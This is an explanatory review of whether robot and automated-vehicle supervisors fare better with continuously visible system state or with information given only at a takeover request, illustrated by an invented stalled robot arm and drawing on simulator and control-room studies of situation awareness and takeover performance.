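# Continuous transparency versus information delivered only at handover in robot supervision

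## What does a supervisor need to know, and when can it be shown?

A supervisor watches an autonomous robot, or is on call for it, and takes control when the autonomy fails. This transfer of control is called a takeover. The designer of the supervisor's screen has to decide how much of the robot's state and reasoning to show, and when. Under continuous transparency, the screen shows both throughout supervision, while a handover-only design shows little during normal operation and gives the detail when the robot signals for help. Researchers have studied this choice mostly in driving simulators and with simulated unmanned vehicles, and much less with real robots.

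### One stalled arm, two screens

An invented example illustrates the difference. A robot arm with a suction gripper lifts an 18-kilogram gear housing off a conveyor and swings it toward a test bench. Twenty seconds into the lift, a seal on the gripper starts to leak, and the pump compensates for a while by running faster. At fifty seconds, the robot's planner can't find a route to the bench that the arm could complete before the grip fails, so the arm stops in mid-air, still holding the housing. The robot sends a takeover request, a signal that asks the supervisor to take control. The suction will hold for another 30 to 50 seconds. The supervisor should lower the housing straight down onto a padded shelf directly below, but might be tempted to treat the stop as a minor fault and press "resume".

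| Moment | Continuous transparency | Handover-only information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s: the lift begins | Load, destination and planned path; curves for suction and pump speed; a forecast of how long the grip will last | A green light and the word "working" |
| 20 s: the seal starts to leak | The pump curve climbs and the forecast shrinks | The same green light |
| 50 s: the arm stalls | A takeover request; the curves and the forecast stay where they were, and the reason for the stop joins them | A takeover request; the curves, the forecast and the reason for the stop all appear for the first time |
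| 80 s: the grip may fail from here on | The same screen, until the supervisor has lowered the load | The same screen, until the supervisor has lowered the load |

From fifty seconds on, both supervisors can see the same information. They also have the same time budget (the time between the request and the moment by which a person must have acted), which is 30 seconds if they plan for the worst case. The first supervisor had the chance of a head start, because the trouble was already visible for half a minute before that, but only if she was looking, and a slowly climbing curve is easy to miss. The second supervisor spent those fifty seconds on other work, and freeing up time for such work may well be the reason for having the robot.

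The case favors the handover-only design in one respect, because the robot noticed its own problem. In a silent failure, the automation doesn't detect the problem, so it sends no request and the light stays green. Many designs also fall between the two, such as screens that give detail when the supervisor asks for it.

### What there is to know

A supervisor needs to know only the facts about the arm that matter to the task. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023), a guide for people who test military systems, describes situation awareness as knowing what is critical to the task at hand and using it to project what comes next. The guide builds on Mica Endsley's 1995 model, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will follow. At the first level, the supervisor notices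 that the arm is still and the suction is falling. At the second, she works out that air is leaking past the seal, so "resume" will not help. At the third, she foresees the housing dropping within the minute. A lapse at any level can spoil the takeover. For example, a supervisor who sees the suction curve falling but blames a faulty sensor has perceived the change correctly but will still press the wrong button.

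Testers can use goal-directed task analysis to find out what belongs on the list for a particular job. They interview experts about the goals of the work, the decisions each goal requires, and the information each decision needs at each level. Green and colleagues warn that this takes considerable time and effort. For the arm, the goal is to keep the housing from falling on anyone, and the decision is whether to resume, hold or lower. To decide, the supervisor needs to know what is under the load, why the arm stopped and how long the grip will last.

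Endsley's levels describe what is in a person's head. A designer also needs to know what to put on the screen, and Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, supplied a scheme for that at the US Army Research Laboratory. By transparency they mean how well an interface lets an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model sorts this information into levels of its own. For the stalled arm, the messages might read:

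- Level 1, goals and current actions: "Moving housing to test bench. Stopped, holding 18 kg. Proposed action: lower to shelf."
- Level 2, reasoning: "Suction is falling although the pump is at full speed, which points to a leaking seal. No route to the bench is short enough."
- Level 3, projected outcomes and uncertainty: "Grip should last another 30 to 50 seconds. Lowering to the shelf takes 12."

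The last message gives a range because of a review by Chen and colleagues of studies on how people read uncertainty. They found the literature far from clear, but concluded that numerical probabilities confuse people and that designers should consider ranges instead.

In Endsley's model, each level of awareness builds on the one before, but the SAT levels are separate aspects, so a screen may leave one out. Chen and colleagues give the example of an operator short of time, who may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome to decide well enough. With thirty seconds left, the supervisor can learn about the seal later if the robot's proposal is good. But if the shelf is full of glassware that the robot's camera cannot see, she is better off knowing why the robot wants to put the load down, so that she can look for another place to put it.

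They do not expect transparency to raise trust. A supervisor who can see that the grip is unreliable should trust it less, and that counts as a success. They also expect transparency to demand more effort, since every added line is something to read, although a display that combines the information well, or projects what will happen next for the operator, can offset some of that effort.

The SAT model grew out of military work on unmanned systems. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and covers robots across several industries. It collects 361 requirements from 14 standards, technical reports and papers, 35 of which concern the visibility of the robot's status. One, from a NASA standard, requires a robot to give the operator its present state and a projection of its future state, for instance battery power against the distance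 still to travel, along with the uncertainty in that projection. This covers SAT levels 1 and 3. For handovers, Mavridou and colleagues add that the robot has to convey the type and severity of an error, because a generic failure notice does not let a person choose a response. The NASA requirement specifies what information the operator must get, but not whether the robot should show it continuously or only when it requests a handover.

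They also noticed that a person who works with a robot has to project both what the robot will do and who will be in control next. Endsley's third level does not obviously include the second. The supervisor who watched the pump curve climb could see a takeover coming, while the one with the green light could not.

### In, on and out of the loop

How much a supervisor knows when a handover request arrives depends on what she was doing before it. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) defined "the loop" for driving in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, after members of a working group from universities, carmakers and public agencies found that they disagreed about its meaning. A driver is in the loop when physically controlling the car and monitoring the situation, on the loop when monitoring while the automation controls the car, and out of the loop when not monitoring, even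 with both hands on the wheel. A robot supervisor has no steering wheel, so she is out of the loop when she is neither controlling the robot nor monitoring it.

Merat and colleagues treat these as positions on a continuum. In their account, monitoring requires the driver to understand how the situation will develop, not just look at the road. By that standard, continuous transparency allows a supervisor to stay on the loop but doesn't ensure it, since someone can look at the pump curve for half a minute while thinking about something else.

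A handover-only design leaves the supervisor out of the loop until the handover and relies on the information delivered then to bring her back in time. Merat and colleagues describe the equivalent in cars, where the driver is deliberately taken out of the loop and only has to respond to takeover requests. They left it to further studies to determine whether people can go straight from being out of the loop to being in control, without a period of monitoring in between. A 1995 experiment that Green and colleagues recount had already given reason for doubt, because people understood the situation less well under full automation than under partial automation or none.

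Cars are a harsher setting than many robots, though, because a car at speed keeps moving while the driver reads, whereas an arm can often stop and hold. The suction arm can hold only briefly, so the design of its screen matters a lot. If it had a mechanical clamp instead of a suction cup, the supervisor could read for ten minutes under either design, and the only loss would be time.

### What, when and how insistently

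An experiment comparing the two designs can easily change more than the timing of the information. Suppose one group gets an always-on screen with curves, reasons and forecasts, and the other gets a buzzer and the words "take over". If the first group does better, the reason may be that the second group never learned why the arm had stopped, rather than the difference in timing. What the screen shows and when it shows it are separate variables. A screen can show all three SAT levels from the start, show all three only at the takeover request, or show level 1 alone continuously.

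Designers must also decide how strongly the information should call for attention. The pump curve can rise without an alert, turn amber at twenty seconds, or set off an alarm that the supervisor must acknowledge. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) arrange such options on a scale of assertiveness. From lowest to highest, the machine shows nothing, displays information neutrally, highlights some of it, recommends an action, interrupts until the person responds, blocks the person's work, or takes control away. The authors advise designers to stay as low on the scale as they can, because an assertive message that misleads can seriously harm performance. They also count any system that filters information as at least moderately assertive, because the person sees only what has already been selected as relevant. A handover-only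 screen arguably filters information in this way throughout normal operation, even though it shows only a green light.

The same paper favours displays that are always present when the situation is complex and uncertain, and displays that appear only when a given condition is met when it is simple and predictable. On that advice, the arm's supervisor would get continuous transparency if loads and seals vary a lot, and information only at handover if every lift is like the last. The advice is sensible but thinly supported. It is based on a review of 120 articles and comments from 21 practitioners, with no measurements of takeovers, and the paper calls for empirical tests.

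Timing and insistence interact. Mavridou and colleagues separate information that keeps a person aware from information that directs a person to act, and the five experts they interviewed found the distinction useful. The experts also pointed out that the first kind can become the second as circumstances change. The pump curve makes this shift at twenty seconds, and if a continuous display cannot mark it, the supervisor has to notice it herself.

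### How experiments measure awareness and takeovers

The most widely accepted test of awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes a simulation partway through, asks the participant questions about it at all three levels, and compares the answers with what was actually happening, as *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* describes. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, a flight-simulator experiment, participants answered 38 questions over six freezes and had to turn to the right to write, which put the flight displays out of sight. The score was the number of correct answers. For the arm, the questions might be whether the pump is running faster than at the start, why, and whether the grip will last as far as the bench.

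Freezing the task is awkward on a real road or with a real load in the air. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* describes an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which the experimenter asks questions while the task continues.

In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate, usually afterwards, how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they had available. The total is usually understanding plus available attention, minus demand.

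Takeover time runs from the takeover request to the person's resumption of control. A short takeover time is not always good, because the supervisor who hits "resume" after two seconds will cause the arm to drop the housing. So experimenters also measure the quality of control after the takeover. Merat and colleagues report that driving studies measure the timing, direction and force of steering, and whether the driver avoids a collision. For the arm, the measures would be how smoothly the load comes down, and where.

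Researchers commonly measure workload through ratings on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental demand, time pressure, effort and similar demands. Workload matters here because supervisors have to read the information that a transparent system displays. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, had people operate unmanned vehicles on an inspection task and found that awareness fell by roughly 20% as workload rose. If a continuous display adds enough work, it could reduce the awareness it is meant to support.

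The simplest reason self-rated and tested awareness can disagree is that people cannot report what they do not know they missed. A supervisor who never noticed the leak may feel fully informed until the freeze. Ratings after the event also depend on memory and on how things turned out. SART totals also depend on attentional demand as well as understanding. In *The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior*, pilots with few flight hours flew a simulator with and without a second task, and their average SART total fell from 21.5 to 18.0 with the second task. Most of the drop came from attentional demand, which rose from 6.3 to 10.7, while the change in their ratings of understanding narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). A lower total can therefore reflect a busier pilot more than one who understood less.

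SAGAT also has a weakness when used to assess continuous transparency, because it hides the screen during questions and so tests what people remember. A supervisor who reasonably leaves the pump speed on the display and glances at it when she needs it may fail a question about it. Green and colleagues decline to rank objective measures above subjective ones because they think the two capture different information, though they note that SART predicts mission performance only weakly.

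Good awareness does not guarantee a good takeover either. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance, so either can occur without the other. A supervisor might lower the housing out of habit, without knowing why the arm had stopped, and her takeover would still look flawless. Green and colleagues therefore advise against inferring good awareness from good performance alone.

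## Does always-visible information improve situation awareness?

Always-visible information improves situation awareness in some experiments and makes no difference in others. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed experiments on transparency in safety-critical work such as supervising drones or running a power plant. They searched for papers published from 2000 to the start of 2021 and kept 17 experimental studies out of 1,714 hits, the oldest from 2014. Nine of the 17 measured situation awareness. With more transparency, awareness improved overall in two of the nine, and understanding and projection improved in one. Two others had mixed results that depended on the design or on how the experimenters measured awareness. Awareness stayed the same in the remaining four, and none of the nine reported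 a fall.

In both studies with an overall improvement, people supervised simulated drones, steered them out of danger by hand and searched for items on the ground. Awareness rose when the display drew a drone's past, present or projected flight path. It also rose when the drone could exchange messages with the operator about its abilities, such as "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path." Workload fell as well. The quoted message is close to a partial takeover request because it names the part of the job the person has to do, so some of the gain may have come from the instruction rather than from seeing the drone's reasoning.

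### Less information against more

All 17 studies reviewed by Van de Merwe and colleagues compared displays with less information to displays with more. The review describes no experiment in which one group got the full detail only when it had to take over. It therefore doesn't address whether showing the detail continuously is better than showing it only at handover.

The results are relevant to the period before the takeover request, when a handover-only screen is a low-transparency screen. If more detail raises awareness, a supervisor using that screen will start the takeover knowing less than one who had the detail throughout. These experiments don't show how much she can catch up once the detail appears.

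The participants are another reason for caution. Twelve of the 17 studies used people with no expertise in the job, typically students or local residents who took part for money or course credit. Four used experts, but two of those counted car drivers as experts, which leaves one study with licensed nuclear operators and one with airline pilots. Relying on novices could bias the results in either direction. A novice might benefit more from an explanation that an expert could work out alone, or less because she doesn't know which line on the screen matters.

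Only one of the 17 studies came from robotics. People supervised a simple robot as it followed a track, and put it back whenever it left the course. In one condition, the robot's messages described what it saw and did, for example "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left." In the other, they also gave the expected outcome, such as avoiding a collision. Awareness did not differ between the conditions, but workload was higher with the longer messages, apparently because people had more text to read. This was a weak test of transparency, because anyone can guess why a robot steers around an obstacle, so the longer messages added almost no information.

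The effect also seems to depend on the person's job. Van de Merwe and colleagues found a moderately positive pattern for awareness, workload and performance when people supervised automation and could step in. The pattern was unclear when people only watched, and only one study of people judging an agent's proposals measured awareness. A person on call for a robot arm fits the first group, so these findings mildly favor continuous transparency, though that group has only five studies.

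### Watching a robot squad member

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida studied one simulated robot in much more depth. The robot, the Autonomous Squad Member, is a small ground vehicle that travels with a group of soldiers. Participants play a soldier who monitors the robot on a display and answers questions about it, but they don't have to take control of it. The fuller displays add the higher levels of the SAT model.

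In the first experiment, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015, *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*) gave 45 students one of three displays, 15 per display. The simplest had four icons that turned green, yellow or red to show the state of the robot's perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications. The middle display added map zones where shelling, radio jamming or rough terrain might hinder the robot, and zones where conditions would help it. The fullest also showed how certain each zone was and the predicted state of the four resources at the end of the route.

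Over six scenarios, the experimenters asked eight questions, 18 times each. The table gives the average scores on five of them.

| Question | Status only | Status and zones | Status, zones, forecast and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are currently green? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Which resources were last reduced? | 79% | 87% | 76% |
| How many hazard zones are visible? | 61% | 88% | 89% |
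| What type of hazard did the robot last go through? | 37% | 79% | 81% |
| Why were the resources reduced? | 31% | 86% | 79% |

The large apparent gain in the last three rows is misleading because the status-only display did not show the zones. For that group the right answer was "I don't know", so the low scores presumably come from students who guessed. Boyce and colleagues thought the comparison unfair and left those questions out when they compared all three groups. On the four questions they kept, the averages were 78%, 78% and 76%. A combined test across those questions was significant (p = 0.014), but no pair of displays differed reliably on any one of them. They also compared the two fuller displays on a wider set of questions and found no difference (p = 0.978).

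Leaving those questions out is fair to the students, but it also hides the most practical benefit of the fuller displays. A soldier who sees the battery icon turn yellow but has no map of the rough ground can't know why it turned, and if the students are any guide, he may make up a reason. The experiment gives no sign of any other benefit. Students who could see the zones were no better at tracking the resources that everyone could see, but they weren't reliably worse either, so the extra symbols did no clear harm.

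*Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) separated projection from uncertainty using four displays, which Bhaskara (2017) describes in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*. The first showed the robot's status and position. The second added an icon for the robot's reasoning, and the third added red blocks for an action's predicted resource use, from one block for low to three for severe. The fourth made some blocks half-transparent to mark uncertainty, so one solid block beside one faint block meant low resource use with a chance of moderate use. Participants had to detect targets in the surroundings while following the robot. The experimenters tested awareness with SAGAT questions after the robot had reacted to an obstacle.

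Awareness improved when the display gave reasoning and predicted outcomes, but not when it also gave uncertainty. Bhaskara takes this as a sign that too much information may overwhelm the operator. That may be right, but overwhelmed operators would normally report a higher workload, and Selkowitz and colleagues found no difference in workload between the displays. People may instead have misread the half-transparent blocks that showed uncertainty, in which case a plain range such as "30 to 50 seconds" might work better.

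Other studies of the same robot had mixed results. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, again reported a significant effect of transparency on awareness, with no difference in workload. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a squad-member study in which a display that included uncertainty improved understanding and projection. Participants also looked at the display for longer at a time, which suggests that they had more to process. In another study, awareness did not improve when the display showed the factors behind its surface-level information.

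Jessie Chen, a co-author of the SAT model and several of these studies, summarizes the program more favorably, saying that operators' task performance consistently improved as the agents became more transparent. Her summary also covers a second project, IMPACT, and it fits experiments in which people accept or reject an agent's plans, where more transparency often helped. But it is too generous for the squad member, because van de Merwe and colleagues found little evidence that a more transparent robot helped people detect targets around them, and the awareness results are mixed.

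### Beside the component or on a separate display

The most useful evidence from professionals comes from nuclear control rooms. Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed operators, which van de Merwe and colleagues describe in their review. In two of them, the automation handled individual plant components. The transparent design showed automatic activity next to each component, so operators who looked at a component also saw what the automation was doing to it. The design also added verbal messages about the automation's activity and dedicated displays for monitoring controllers and programs in detail.

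With this design, operators responded faster to minor and major upsets, noticed more deviations in the process and achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up. They also rated the task as less complex. Their self-rated situation awareness (SART) rose in only one of the two experiments. The messages that raised it gave the cause of a failure as well as the equipment that had failed, whereas those in the other experiment gave only the equipment. For the robot arm, such a message would be "arm stopped because the seal is leaking" rather than just "arm stopped".

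In the remaining experiment, an automated agent ran a cold start of the whole plant by itself, while operators monitored it and intervened when the sequence was interrupted. One group had to work out what the agent was doing from the plant's readings. The other had the same readings and two extra displays that continuously showed the current step in the sequence, any alerts, and the agent's past and upcoming actions. The operators with the extra displays were no more aware of the process, did not rate their workload differently and were no better at reaching their goals. They were worse at noticing process deviations and verifying system information.

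Van de Merwe and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Operators may lack the capacity to watch the process and the agent at the same time, and a separate display may draw attention away from the plant. With the robot arm, for example, the supervisor can see the load and the grip forecast in one glance if the forecast appears right beside the gripper in the camera image. If the forecast is on a second monitor with the planner's log, she could miss the housing starting to tilt while she reads the log.

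The experiments don't isolate placement as the cause. The component design also included some separate displays. The automation changed between experiments, from many small controllers to one agent in charge of the plant, which gave the operators a different job. The awareness test also changed, from SART to the Process Overview Measure. A cleaner experiment would keep the plant-wide agent and vary only where the information about it appears. Until someone runs that experiment, placing information next to the thing it describes is a reasonable choice, supported by some evidence from professionals.

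### Rated and tested awareness

Studies probably disagree partly because they measure situation awareness differently. In one experiment in the review, people worked with an agent that proposed plans for a joint mission of helicopters and drones. Symbols showing the agent's reasoning, projected outcomes and uncertainty raised people's SAGAT scores but made no difference to their SART scores, so the experiment would have found no effect if it had used only SART. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that SART may reflect people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

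In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) compared 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 primary studies and 38 measurement tools. They concluded that SAGAT had the most extensive evidence of validity, despite concerns about its usability. This supports giving SAGAT more weight, so the helicopter result counts for more than a null result from ratings would. The evidence for an awareness gain in the nuclear control room is weaker because the operators rated themselves. Their faster responses and better detection of deviations are firmer evidence because they don't depend on self-ratings.

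### When a valid explanation changes nothing

A later meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) is more favorable to transparency than the review. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) describe its findings in words in *Transparent systems, opaque results*. Transparency made people and automation faster together, with a medium effect. It also significantly increased situation awareness, for which they give no effect size, and dependence on the automation, for which they call the effect medium to large. They call the effect on accuracy large in their introduction but small to medium in their discussion, which is odd because Wickens also co-wrote the meta-analysis. It's safest to take only the direction of the accuracy effect from their account.

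Depending more on the automation helps only when the automation is right. If the arm wrongly proposes a shelf with glassware on it, a display that makes the supervisor more willing to agree increases the chance that the supervisor will approve the mistake.

Pharmer and colleagues tested whether transparency helps people tell good advice from bad. Psychology undergraduates working online steered a simulated ship away from a collision with the help of an imperfect aid called Caskade. In each of 40 scenarios, the aid gave its advice after 16 seconds, and the student then had eight seconds to pause the ship and choose a maneuver. Thirty-two of the scenarios required a turn. The researchers measured how often students followed the advice and how far apart the ships passed. They did not measure situation awareness, so the study is evidence only about how people act when given transparency.

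In the first experiment, 72 students learned before starting that the aid considered collision regulations as well as safety and efficiency. The regulations generally favor a right turn, behind the other ship. Students followed the aid's correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, up from 48% in an earlier version of the study, where the aid ignored the regulations. They followed wrong advice 68% of the time, down from 85%. Pharmer and colleagues attribute these changes to the explanation, but they had also changed the algorithm, and the comparison is between two studies rather than randomly assigned groups. They report in the discussion of the first experiment that safety improved over the earlier study, but in the general discussion that it did not.

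The second experiment is the better test because it varied only the display. Fifty-six students used the same aid, whose advice to turn was right 75% of the time. Half also saw a confidence figure beside each recommendation, which was lower on harder problems, where the aid made more mistakes. Students followed the advice 75.3% of the time with the figure and 72.2% without it, which was not a significant difference. Safety and trust did not change either. When the aid was wrong, students with the figure followed it 60.6% of the time, against 51.3% for the others. That difference was not significant, but it gives no hint that the figure helped students catch errors.

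One reason may be that the displayed confidence varied too little. On the hardest problems the aid showed a confidence of 65% to 69%, and it was right about 59% of the time. On the easiest ones it showed 75% to 80%, and it was always right. Its accuracy therefore differed by about 40 points, but the confidence it showed differed by at most 15. Students in both groups also got feedback after every scenario, and could have learned from it which problems were hard. Compliance did fall with difficulty across the experiment, from 81% on the easiest problems to 64% on the hardest. A display with a wider range of confidence values might have worked better. So might one that showed where each turn would take the ship, which Pharmer and colleagues suggest for future research.

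So a supervisor may gain little from accurate, relevant information that is always on the screen if she could have found it elsewhere. The track robot had a similar problem, because its messages explained what was already obvious. The gains were bigger when the display showed something people couldn't otherwise see, such as a drone's planned path or why a piece of equipment had failed.

### How far awareness carries over to performance

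If a continuous display raises awareness, the supervisor should do her job better, but *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, a meta-analysis by Yuan, Zhao and Jia (2026), found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance. The meta-analysis drew on 265 effect sizes in all, covering this association and seven factors that might shape awareness. Of those factors, the type of task had the strongest association with awareness. This fits the uneven results for supervising and monitoring in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, and is one more reason not to assume that a result from squad-member monitoring applies to a robot arm.

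An earlier meta-analysis by Bakdash and colleagues (2021) found a weaker link between awareness and performance, with an average correlation of 0.26 across 678 effects from 77 papers. Squaring that correlation shows that awareness is associated with about 7% of the variation in performance. The plausible range for a single effect was wide, from −0.15 to 0.60, so awareness may predict performance well in some settings and not at all in others.

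Bakdash and colleagues conclude that a design that improves awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. An experimenter therefore has to measure the takeover itself to know whether the arm's supervisor will put the housing down safely.

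## Which design leads to better takeovers when the two are compared?

In two driving-simulator experiments from 2019, drivers took over sooner with a continuous display than with a takeover request alone, though in one experiment the difference was clear only when the display also chimed. In both experiments, the continuous display showed the problem earlier than the takeover request did, and that extra time may have helped drivers more than having the information continuously.

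### Sixty drivers and a trivia quiz

Gaspar, Shull and colleagues (2019), in *Using Human-Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Vehicles*, put 60 drivers aged 25 to 40 in a simulator at the University of Iowa. For most of a 40-minute drive on an interstate, the car steered and controlled its speed by itself while the driver answered trivia questions on a tablet. The promise of a $15 bonus for high scores gave drivers a reason to keep looking at the tablet. Eight times, the automation lost the lane lines and the car drifted onto the right shoulder. The car issued a takeover request in six of these failures and gave no sign of trouble in the other two.

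The researchers randomly assigned each driver one of three displays in the instrument panel:

- Request only: a green road icon showed that the automation was on. Once the car had drifted almost out of its lane, a red steering wheel replaced the icon and an audio warning told the driver to take over.
- Confidence bar: a bar under the icon also showed how confident the automation was of keeping its lane. Five seconds before the request, a lane line vanished from the icon, and the bar shrank and turned yellow.
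- Bar and chime: the display was the same, but a chime sounded when the bar turned yellow.

This is a limited form of continuous transparency. Drivers could see that confidence had dropped and which lane line was missing, but the display didn't forecast where the car would go. Gaspar and colleagues plot the response times without stating the averages, so the table gives the direction of each difference and any p-value they report.

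| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time to look up after the request | Shorter with the bar (p = 0.018) and with the bar and chime (p = 0.0004) than with the request only |
| Takeover time | Shorter with the bar and chime than with the request only (p = 0.0085) or the bar alone (p = 0.0026) |
| Time to first steering movement | No significant difference, though the request-only group appeared quickest |
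| Trust and comfort | Higher in the request-only group |

Gaspar and colleagues see a clear advantage for continuous feedback and write that both groups with a bar took control faster. Their pairwise tests support this only for the group that also had a chime. They report no significant difference in takeover time between the bar alone and the request alone. The chime group also differed more reliably from the bar group than from the request-only group, which is odd if the bar alone made drivers faster. The overall test across the three groups barely reached significance (p = 0.0472), so even the advantage of the chime needs to be replicated. In *Using Human–Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Driving*, apparently the journal version of the same experiment, Shull, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) conclude more cautiously that combining sight and sound may improve takeovers compared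 with either the visual display alone or no feedback.

The drivers with the silent bar did look up sooner, but they were not necessarily ready to drive sooner. In another part of the Iowa experiment, the tablet went black 0.3 seconds before the request in three of the six announced failures. The researchers hoped this would free the driver's attention. Drivers looked up sooner when this happened (p = 0.0003) but took control later (p = 0.003). A supervisor who looks at a robot's screen may likewise need time to understand what she sees.

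The steering result is harder to interpret. The difference wasn't significant, so it may not need an explanation. Gaspar and colleagues suggest that the request-only drivers grabbed the wheel by instinct, while the others were better prepared and so less hasty. That's possible, but preparation would presumably also have been the explanation if the better-informed drivers had steered first.

Drivers took control before the request in 25 of 360 opportunities (60 drivers with six announced failures each), or about 7%. Continuous transparency should produce such early takeovers, although a driver with only the green icon could also have noticed the car drifting. Early takeovers complicate the comparison of takeover times, which are measured from the request. An average that excludes them omits the drivers whom the display may have helped most.

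The trust ratings are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The bar turned yellow and then recovered four times without any failure, and the request-only group saw none of these false alarms. The drivers with a bar may have trusted the car less because they understood its limits better, as Gaspar and colleagues suggest, or because the false alarms bothered them.

### Visibility, early notice and sound

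The group with the bar and chime differed from the request-only group in three ways. Its drivers could see the bar throughout, they got notice five seconds earlier, and a sound accompanied that notice. Any of these could have made them faster. Comparing the silent bar with the request alone removes the chime, but doesn't separate the effect of seeing the bar from the effect of early notice. Only the comparison between the two groups with a bar isolates a single factor, the chime, and it shows that the chime made takeovers faster.

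The yellow bar gave drivers about five extra seconds, which is about as much time as some takeovers allow in total. Van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger (2016), in *Supporting the changing driver's task*, describe an earlier experiment in which drivers who had not been watching the road could still avoid a stationary object if they received a request five to seven seconds ahead. A review of automated-vehicle takeovers by McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues found that performance is affected by the time budget, the presence of a takeover request, and whether people see, hear or feel that request. The Iowa displays changed several of these factors at once.

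*Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019), a master's thesis from Toronto, removed the difference in sound but widened the difference in notice. In it, 19 drivers got a takeover request six seconds before a failure, and 17 others had a windshield display that showed the automation's reliability on seven levels throughout the drive. Both groups heard the same beep six seconds before the failure, but the reliability display had already dropped to level 5 at 26 seconds before it, level 4 at 20 seconds and level 3 at 14 seconds. All the drivers could work on a word-matching task on a tablet, and they also drove without either display for comparison.

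Drivers could predict some failures, in which the car followed the edge line into a turning lane at an intersection they had learned to watch for. Others came without any cue on a straight road. Drivers with the reliability display took control sooner than those with the takeover request alone, by 1.8 seconds in the predictable failure and 2.2 seconds in the unpredictable one. In the latter, 82% of them took control before the car veered, compared with 41% of those with the request alone and none of those without a display. They also steered more smoothly in the predictable failure, with a range of steering angles 8.5 degrees narrower than in the request-only group. Hopkins found no clear difference in the quality of control in the unpredictable failure, perhaps because drivers could not learn what was coming by looking up at an empty, straight road.

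Hopkins herself calls the comparison unfair to the takeover request. Every drop in the reliability display came before a failure, so the display just gave drivers more time to prepare. She also told drivers with the display that they could take over whenever they thought it necessary, without waiting for the threshold, whereas she told the others that the request meant they should take over. That permission may explain some of the earlier takeovers.

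Drivers seem to have used the long warning less than one might expect. Both groups put their hands on the wheel at about the same time, soon after the beep, and worked on the tablet at similar rates in the 30 seconds before the failure. If the falling levels had made drivers return their attention to the road well in advance, they should have reached for the wheel earlier and their tablet work should have slowed more. Perhaps most drivers waited for the beep, and those who had noticed the levels falling then needed less time to decide.

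### An experiment that could separate them

A better experiment would vary the early notice separately from the visibility of the detail. The table describes six groups, which all get the same takeover request at the same moment.

| Signal five seconds before the request | Detail appears only at the request | Detail visible throughout |
|---|---|---|
| None | A green icon until the request | A confidence bar that the simulator holds at full until the request |
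| Silent | A plain yellow light | A bar that turns yellow |
| With sound | A plain yellow light and a chime | A bar that turns yellow, and a chime |

Comparing the two groups in the same row would show what visibility adds when the notice is the same. Within a column, comparing the first row with the second would show the effect of early notice, and comparing the second with the third would show the effect of sound. The two groups in each row would also have to get the same number of false alarms. The experimenter would start the clock when the trouble begins, rather than at the request, to count early takeovers properly.

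The Iowa experiment covered roughly three of these six groups: the one with no early signal and no detail, and the two with a bar that turns yellow. The most useful group to add would be one with an early chime and no bar. If those drivers took over as quickly and as well as drivers who had both the chime and the bar, the bar would have added nothing to the takeover.

Even if early notice is the whole purpose of continuous transparency, a designer can provide it without a continuous display. If the robot arm can detect at twenty seconds that its pump is speeding up, it can chime then, and the supervisor's screen can show a green light until that point. It therefore makes sense to consider early notice and continuous transparency separately, though someone choosing between the two Iowa displays as built has no reason to do so.

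The drawback of an early chime is that it will often be a false alarm. Each Iowa driver with a bar was due to see it turn yellow ten times, and in four of those cases the automation recovered by itself. Requesting a takeover at every yellow bar would have produced four unnecessary requests out of ten. With a visible bar, the driver can glance at it, keep a hand near the wheel and see whether the automation recovers. This may be the best argument for continuous transparency, but it depends on whether people can use the display to tell a passing problem from one that requires a takeover. Experiments should therefore also record what drivers do during the false alarms.

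### Failures that the automation misses

In the two silent failures, the car drifted just as far as in the others but made no request. The icon stayed green, and the bar, for drivers who had one, stayed full. Only one of the 60 drivers responded correctly and in time to both failures. If the driver didn't act, the simulator eventually jerked the car back into its lane. In 63 of the 120 silent failures, the jerk made the driver look up, and in seven the driver took control only afterwards.

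Afterwards, Gaspar and colleagues asked the drivers how likely they would have been to take control without an alert. The average answer was 3.88, near the middle of a scale from 1 (very likely) to 7 (very unlikely). The drivers had performed far worse than their answers suggested.

A confidence bar can't help with such a failure, because it shows the automation's own estimate, which is wrong. It could even do harm, since a driver may take a full bar to mean that all is well. A display of raw readings is less prone to this problem. If the arm's software failed to recognize a leaking seal, its forecast might still show several minutes of grip remaining, but the pump speed curve would climb, and a supervisor who noticed could catch the leak.

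But a raw reading would help her only if she were looking at it. The Iowa drivers had a kind of raw reading in their view of the road, and a car sliding onto the shoulder is a clearer sign of trouble than a pump curve, but almost all of them were looking at the trivia questions.

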